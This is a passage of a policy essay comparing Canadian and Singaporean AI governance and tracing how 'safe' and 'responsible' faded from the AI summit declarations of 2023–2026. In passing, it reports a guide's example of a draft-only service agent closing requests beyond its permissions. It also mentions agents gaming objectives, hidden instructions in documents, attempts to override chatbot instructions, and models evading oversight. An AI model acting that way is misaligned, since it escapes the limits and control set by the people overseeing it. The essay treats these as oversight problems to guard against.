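They also noticed that few entries showed a completed impact assessment, and cited researchers at Western University who had found public assessments for only 4 per cent of 303 automated tools, or about 12. In 2024, *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, an article in The Conversation, counted 18 assessments published since 2019. About 160 of the register's systems were in production, so 18 assessments would cover roughly one in nine of them.

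These figures do not give a rate of non-compliance, because they come from different dates and lists, and many registered systems make no administrative decisions and need no assessment. The 86 per cent built for employees may still be covered, since an employee may use them to decide a claim or a visa application. Calculating the rate would require the number of systems that fall under the directive, which is missing. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Teresa Scassa suggested linking each entry to its assessments. If departments also had to give a reason where no assessment exists, anyone could calculate the compliance rate.

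The Secretariat has known about the weakness for some time. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, which drew on 2024 interviews with the officials who oversee the assessment, found uneven quality and no requirement for departments to work with the central team. That autumn, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments submit a signed summary of their compliance. This would help, though departments would still be vouching for themselves.

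Outside auditors can find problems that a questionnaire won't reveal. CP24 (2026) reported in May that Ontario's auditor general had found thousands of provincial civil servants using unsafe AI websites, and inaccuracies in AI note-taking tools used by some doctors. The federal directive doesn't apply to Ontario, but even where it does apply, its assessment wouldn't detect staff opening unsafe websites on their own, because teams complete it only for systems they plan to launch.

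### The push for adoption and the guide to agents

Canada's public service AI strategy for 2025 to 2027 uses "responsible" differently, to describe how departments should adopt AI, as with Britain's renamed unit. The strategy takes adoption itself as the goal, which the Government of Canada (2025) summed up as "responsible adoption of AI" for better services, a more efficient workplace and faster scientific discovery. A new AI Centre of Expertise was to help departments find uses for AI, buy systems and share code.

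Pressure to adopt AI grew in 2026. In September the Prime Minister of Canada launched Digital Transformation Canada, which brings together the government's shared IT agency, its digital service and some functions of the Treasury Board Secretariat. In November, Pringle (2026) reported in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* that the new body would lead AI adoption and that the budget had set aside C$1 billion over five years for transforming government technology. The government also remained on track to cut the public service by 10 per cent by 2029. If oversight of the directive ever moves to the new body, the officials who check AI systems will work for an organisation whose success depends on departments using those systems.

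The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2026, warns that employees under work pressure can begin to treat a system's recommendations as decisions, and that their own skills can fade. The guide covers AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text, and uses meeting scheduling to illustrate four levels of autonomy. At the first level, software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the fourth, the software monitors everyone's calendars and reschedules meetings within set limits.

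The guide adds two principles to FASTER. Bounded autonomy means an agent has narrow permissions, such as "read only" or "draft only", and a named human owner. Recoverability means staff can pause the agent and restore a safe state, which requires a stop switch outside the agent and logs the agent cannot alter. In one of the guide's cases, a service agent that should only draft replies starts closing people's requests during a busy period. The remedy is to deny it permission to close requests, pause it automatically if it tries, and have a tested way to reopen them.

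Much of this guidance on "responsible" use is AI safety work. Officials should plan for agents that optimise for the wrong objective or take shortcuts, for hidden instructions in documents, and for stolen credentials. AI safety researchers have studied these problems for years. The guide is advisory, and is tied to binding rules mainly where an agent helps to make an administrative decision and the directive applies.

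### Singapore's playbook and its tools

Singapore's Government Technology Agency, GovTech, builds software for other public bodies and has treated responsible AI largely as an engineering task. Its Responsible AI Playbook explains to officers how to develop, evaluate, deploy and monitor a system. GovTech describes it as guidance on evaluating "AI safety". In Singapore, then, "responsible" is the broader term and includes "safety", which covers both ordinary failures, such as a government chatbot producing abuse, and deliberate attacks on a system.

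Teams can use two software tools, Litmus and Sentinel, to apply parts of the playbook. Litmus tests an application by sending it prompts designed to provoke unwanted responses and assessing the replies, so that developers can fix problems before the public uses the application. Sentinel provides guardrails for the running application by filtering what goes into or comes out of a model. These software guardrails are unrelated to the legal obligations that Australia called guardrails.

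If an agency runs a chatbot that answers questions about public housing, Sentinel can check each message for attempts to override the chatbot's instructions and for requests unrelated to housing. It can then check the reply for offensive content or leaked instructions. The agency decides how to respond to the results, for example by blocking the message or passing it to a person. These checks are more useful to a developer than a principle of "fairness" or "security", and the agency doesn't have to build them from scratch.

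### How LionGuard 2 works and how GovTech tested it

Most commercial filters were trained mainly on standard American or British English and can miss harmful language in Singaporeans' everyday writing. Singlish, the local form of English, mixes in words from Malay, Tamil and several Chinese languages. "CECA", for instance, is the name of Singapore's trade agreement with India, but some people online use it as an insult for Indian workers. A filter without local knowledge may not detect the insult.

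GovTech built LionGuard 2, which detects harmful text in English, Chinese, Malay and, to a lesser extent, Tamil. An OpenAI model first turns the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A much smaller classifier then uses those numbers to estimate whether the text falls into categories such as hate, insults, sexual content, violence or self-harm, and how severe it is. Only the small classifier needs training, so GovTech can adapt it to local speech without retraining a large language model.

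In a 2025 paper, GovTech researchers and an academic co-author compared LionGuard 2 with commercial and open-source filters on 17 benchmarks, some specific to Singapore and others in general English. It outperformed several of these filters. According to an earlier paper, the original LionGuard outperformed widely used filters on Singlish text by 14 per cent at separating safe from unsafe content and by up to 51 per cent at naming the type of harm.

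GovTech also made part of the test material. RabakBench, a local benchmark of over 5,000 examples in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, started from real Singlish web content. Its makers used language models to write harder examples and labelled them by a majority vote among several models, after checking which models agreed best with human judgment. This is a sensible way to get data for languages that have little of it, but it gave the filter's builders a large part in deciding what counted as a correct answer. An outside test would therefore be worth more than another of their own.

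Even if a filter scores well, the agency still has to choose how strict to make it. A stricter setting will stop more abuse but also more legitimate messages. For example, it might block someone who has to use violent words to tell a social services chatbot about violence at home. No setting would catch a polite, fluent reply that gives the wrong pension amount, because that reply contains nothing offensive.

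### Singapore's framework for agents and its rules for officials

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates and promotes the digital economy, published a model framework for AI agents. Under the framework, organisations should limit risks before deployment, keep humans meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout, and give users enough information and training to use agents responsibly. The first two recommendations are similar to the bounded autonomy and named owner in Canada's guide. The framework is voluntary and covers companies as well as public bodies, while Canada's guide is for its own officials.

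Singapore's binding rules for officials are mostly about data. Public agencies are exempt from the country's general data protection law and follow the government's own data and technology rules instead. Under the Public Sector (Governance) Act of 2018, an official who discloses or misuses government data without authority can be fined up to S$5,000, imprisoned for up to two years, or both. An officer who leaks a citizen's records into a chatbot may therefore commit a crime. The law has no comparable offence for launching a chatbot without testing it with Litmus. Since 2023 the government has let officers use generative AI if they keep confidential material out of public tools and take responsibility for the work they produce. It has also given them internal tools, including an assistant called Pair.

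### Checking without an outside enforcer

Critics object that in both countries the government checks itself. A Canadian department answers the questionnaire, picks the reviewer and publishes the result. The Treasury Board can impose consequences on departments that break the directive, but it is part of the same government and also wants departments to adopt AI. In Singapore, agencies can choose whether to use the tools, and can launch a system regardless of the test results.

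The governments have a reasonable case. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), answers prepared for its minister, officials cited the strategy, the policy tools and the public register as the ways to keep AI use responsible. Rules inside government are also quicker to change than statutes. The Secretariat expanded an earlier version of the impact assessment, which had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, without waiting for Parliament. Singapore makes an even more practical argument, that a busy developer is more likely to use a ready-made filter than to read a framework, and that a filter stops some harmful messages whether or not anyone is inspecting the agency.

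This case is convincing for low-risk tools and for the early stages of a project. It is weaker where a system helps refuse someone a benefit or a visa, because the person harmed needs somebody outside the department who can demand the evidence. Canadians can still go to court or complain to an independent watchdog, but they first have to find out that a system was involved, and they often can't learn this from the public record. Canada's written rules already set the right duties for such decisions, and the most useful next step would be to let its auditor general check a sample of the assessments against the systems they describe. Singapore could begin by publishing Litmus results for the chatbots the public uses.

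## How "safe" and "responsible" fared in the AI summit texts, 2023 to 2026

Australia, Britain, Canada and Singapore choose their own wording in domestic policy, but they also sign joint texts on AI that dozens of other governments must accept. The best known come from the summits at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). None of the texts is binding. Australia, Canada and Singapore endorsed all four, and Britain endorsed all but the Paris text.

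### Counting the words

The UK government published the first two texts, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement, and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the New Delhi declaration.

The count covers only body text, not titles, headings or lists of signatories. It includes every word that begins with "responsib" or "safe", except "safeguard" and its variants. The figures in brackets are rates per 1,000 words, because the Bletchley text is much longer than the others. One row leaves out the names of events, documents and institutes, because a government that mentions the "AI Safety Summit" may be referring only to a meeting.

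| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul leaders 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words (approx.) | 1,135 | 682 | 796 | 890 |
| "Safe", "safety" | 15 (13.2) | 12 (17.6) | 6 (7.5) | 0 |
| "Safe", "safety", without names | 14 (12.3) | 7 (10.3) | 5 (6.3) | 0 |
| "Responsible", "responsibility", "responsibly" | 4 (3.5) | 1 (1.5) | 0 | 0 |

Excluding names, the rate of "safe" words falls from each summit to the next. Seoul has the highest rate when names are included, because five of its 12 "safe" words are in names such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the summit. "Responsible" and related words were never common, and a fall from four uses to zero would mean little if the four had been incidental.

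### How governments used the two words

In two of the four uses, "responsible" describes AI itself. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that AI should be "safe, in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and later resolved to ensure "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible AI that is safe". These are the only such uses in the four texts, and both times "safe" is next to "responsible". The other two uses are a "particularly strong responsibility" of frontier developers for the safety of their systems, and a hope that people can harness AI's benefits "responsibly".

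Safety was much more prominent in the Bletchley text. Governments warned that the most capable models could cause "catastrophic" harm through misuse or loss of control, and agreed on an agenda of shared research, safety testing and risk-based policies.

At Seoul, the leaders kept only the developers' "particular responsibility", which is a duty of companies, whereas the Canadian directive and the Australian policy put duties on public bodies. Safety also appeared less often on its own. In five of its seven substantive uses, it is one of three aims, alongside innovation and inclusion.

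The ministers' statement of the following day has 25 "safe" words, not counting its headings. That is more than any of the four texts in the table, so the statement looks at first like an exception to the decline. However, one of the 25 is in "social safety nets" and another is in a phrase about protecting employees' "rights and safety". The statement has only two "responsib" words, one about the developers' duty again and the other in "responsible utilization" of AI in creative work. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the statement with the leaders' texts.

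In an annex to their declaration, leaders came closer to using the label, calling safety "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation". This wording makes safety part of being responsible, much as Singapore's playbook does, but governments did not repeat the phrase in Paris or New Delhi.

The ministers were also more specific about danger than the leaders. They described models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight, and they planned to work out thresholds for severe risk in time for the Paris summit. The Paris statement has no thresholds. It includes "safe" in two lists of adjectives and "safety" in a list of topics, mentions "Trust and Safety" in general terms, and praises the cooperation at earlier summits, but none of these passages assigns anyone a task.

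### What filled the space

"Responsible" does not appear to have replaced "safe" in the summit texts, since both words became less common between 2023 and 2026 and other words took their place.

| Words beginning with | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul leaders 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "inclusiv" | 6 (5.3) | 5 (7.3) | 4 (5.0) | 0 |
| "sustainab" | 3 (2.6) | 3 (4.4) | 6 (7.5) | 0 |
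| "secur" | 1 (0.9) | 2 (2.9) | 2 (2.5) | 3 (3.4) |
| "trust" | 3 (2.6) | 2 (2.9) | 4 (5.0) | 4 (4.5) |
| "voluntar" | 0 | 0 | 1 (1.3) | 10 (11.2) |
| "risk" | 18 (15.9) | 4 (5.9) | 1 (1.3) | 0 |

In the Paris text, "sustainable" appeared as often as "safe", and "inclusive" appeared at a slightly lower rate than in the Bletchley text. A year later, both words had disappeared too. The New Delhi text uses "secure" and "trusted" where it might have used "safe", and "voluntary" is the word that became much more common. The disappearance of "risk" is probably more significant than anything in the first table, because governments can discuss safety without using the word "safe", but it is hard to do so without mentioning any risk.

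Governments kept one sentence but reworded it. In 2023 they affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In 2026 they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important".

"Secure" covers some, but far from all, of what "safe" covered. A model can be secure, in that nobody can steal or tamper with it, and still help its owner design a pathogen. "Trusted" is even further in meaning from "safe", since people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

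### Softer drafts in Paris and New Delhi

The Paris wording became weaker before the summit began. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, reports that an early draft contained a commitment to "clear monitoring" of progress on the voluntary promises from Bletchley and Seoul. In the final text, governments only "note" those promises, which in diplomatic usage is just short of ignoring them, according to eTrade for all. Hersey also reports that the draft's reference to the work of the international network of AI safety institutes was removed.

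Transformer's *Leaked* reproduces a draft dated 30 January 2025 that is almost identical to the final statement and already has the weaker sentence. The change therefore came at least eleven days before the summit opened, so it can't have been a response to the speech there by the US vice president, JD Vance, who said he had not come "to talk about AI safety". The drafters may still have weakened the sentence because they expected the new American administration to object, but the United States refused to sign anyway.

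A similar change happened much faster in New Delhi. On 8 February 2026 the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) listed the summit's seven themes, including "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment". In the declaration of 19 February these became "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". The consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that negotiators also changed a planned "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools and tests, to a "Trusted AI Commons". DGA Group attributes some of the softening to "external pressure" but does not name the country that applied it.

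The declaration's verbs also became weaker. Governments "take note of" six of the summit's initiatives, including the flagship charter on spreading access to AI. The declaration therefore treated nearly everything the host wanted as weakly as safety had been treated in Paris a year earlier.

### Who endorsed each text

| | Bletchley | Seoul leaders | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 28 | 10 | 58 | 90 |
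| Other endorsers | EU | EU | EU, African Union Commission | EU, a UN agricultural fund |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement, for different reasons, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Vance wanted the discussion to move from danger to opportunity. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not go far enough on national security. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025) suggested Britain's refusal could be read as a defence of the Bletchley legacy.

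Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi text undermines that reading. The text is no clearer on global governance than the Paris one, and it does not mention weapons, cyber attacks or Bletchley. Either the British government's standards had changed, or the reasons it gave in Paris were incomplete.

### Why the words disappeared

The most obvious explanation is the change of government in Washington. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that the word "safety" does not appear in the statement on AI that G7 leaders issued in Canada in 2025. He also reports that some Republicans believe "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. The administration's AI plan recommended removing diversity and climate change from a federal guide to AI risks. "Safe", "inclusive" and "sustainable" disappeared between the Paris statement, which the United States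 rejected, and the New Delhi declaration, which it endorsed.

This fits very well, but the evidence is circumstantial, and the US government does use the word "safe". US budget office guidance from April 2025, quoted in Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), gives priority to AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". Brookings puts more weight on the New Delhi text's voluntary and non-binding terms, which allowed the United States to endorse it in the same week that the US delegate said his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The text's ten uses of "voluntary" may have mattered as much to the Americans as the absence of "safe".

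France's own preferences probably explain the Paris text better than American politics does. Kraus notes that France had turned against strict rules for general-purpose models by late 2023, a year before the US election, partly to protect the French AI company Mistral. Anne Bouverot, the summit's French organiser, dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", and banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

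India's change of theme to spreading AI and its benefits explains why so much of the New Delhi declaration is about access, skills and energy. It doesn't explain why negotiators took "safe" out of a heading that India had chosen. In its overview from eleven days earlier, India repeatedly referred to "responsible" and "inclusive" AI and described plans for an Indian AI safety institute.

The signatures are evidence against another possible explanation, that a larger and more varied group could no longer agree on the old words. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so the wording did not change because the original countries had left. The G7 dropped "safety" with only seven member countries. In 2024 the whole UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution with "safe, secure and trustworthy" in its title, and GPAI's ministers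 used the same three adjectives in New Delhi in the month of the summit.

A larger group did change the agenda. Brookings links the move towards access to a fear in much of the world of being excluded from AI by cost, regulation or systems that don't suit local needs. A government with few computing resources and no frontier developers has good reason to care more about access than about testing models developed abroad. But the texts could add paragraphs on access without dropping safety, since earlier ones had covered both in two pages.

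### The network of institutes changes its name

The last explanation is that safety moved from leaders' texts to specialists, who could work on it without summits. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members included Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and the United States. The network's *Mission Statement* promised technical cooperation on "AI safety research, testing, and guidance".

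In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the change reflected "evolving priorities" and the need to keep up with the technology. The announcement uses "safety" only in the network's old name. Britain had renamed its own institute in February 2025, and the United States followed in June with a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Australia chose "AI Safety Institute" for its new one.

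The work has continued. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announces agreed practices and open questions for automated testing, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes a further meeting in Seoul. A sound testing method is more useful than the choice of adjective in a declaration to a government that wants to know whether a model can help with a cyber attack.

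Still, this explains how some safety work survived, but not why leaders stopped mentioning it. If they had deliberately handed the subject to the network, they would probably have endorsed its work in the summit texts, but the Paris drafters removed mention of it. The network also has a narrower job than the one ministers set themselves in Seoul. Its testers can measure what a model is able to do, but it has not taken over the governments' job of deciding how much danger is too much.

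### What the counts miss

The table covers only the declarations, and other documents from New Delhi use the missing words freely. CPPR's *India AI Summit* quotes the framework for the Trusted AI Commons on "responsible AI principles" and describes its planned collection of safety tools. So much of the safety content remained even though "AI safety" was dropped from the summit's title. New India Samachar's *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) reported that India also claimed a world record when 250,946 people took a "Responsible AI Pledge" in 24 hours.

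The label "safety" can also suggest more than a commitment covers. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described two voluntary promises by AI companies as "safety commitments". *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test them better in underrepresented languages. Better language testing could prevent harm, but neither promise deals directly with weapons or loss of control.

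A word count also gives the same weight to a firm commitment and a passing adjective. Here it probably understates the change, because the "safe" words that remained in the Paris text were mostly adjectives and compliments.

### Whether the words will return in Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its officials told ThePrint that, after summits named for safety, action and impact, they chose the plain name "Geneva AI Summit" because it was inclusive and neutral.

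Both words are back in the Swiss plans for the 2027 summit. In August 2026 the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) named prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI" as two priorities. "Safe" already looks more likely to be dropped than "responsible", because the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the second priority in full but restates it a few lines later as "responsible and trustworthy use".

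In its 2026 diplomacy, Switzerland has also leaned towards concerns usually associated with "responsible AI". The Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke for about 40 countries at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance in July. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he called for AI rooted in human rights and warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions.

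These are the host's intentions, and India's experience shows that such intentions can count for little once negotiations begin. In November the Swiss MP Gerhard Andrey demanded more than a nice group photo from the summit (Andrey (2026), in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*). A good test would be whether governments in Geneva return to the risk thresholds that their ministers promised in Seoul and then dropped, which would matter more than whether the text says "safe" or "responsible".
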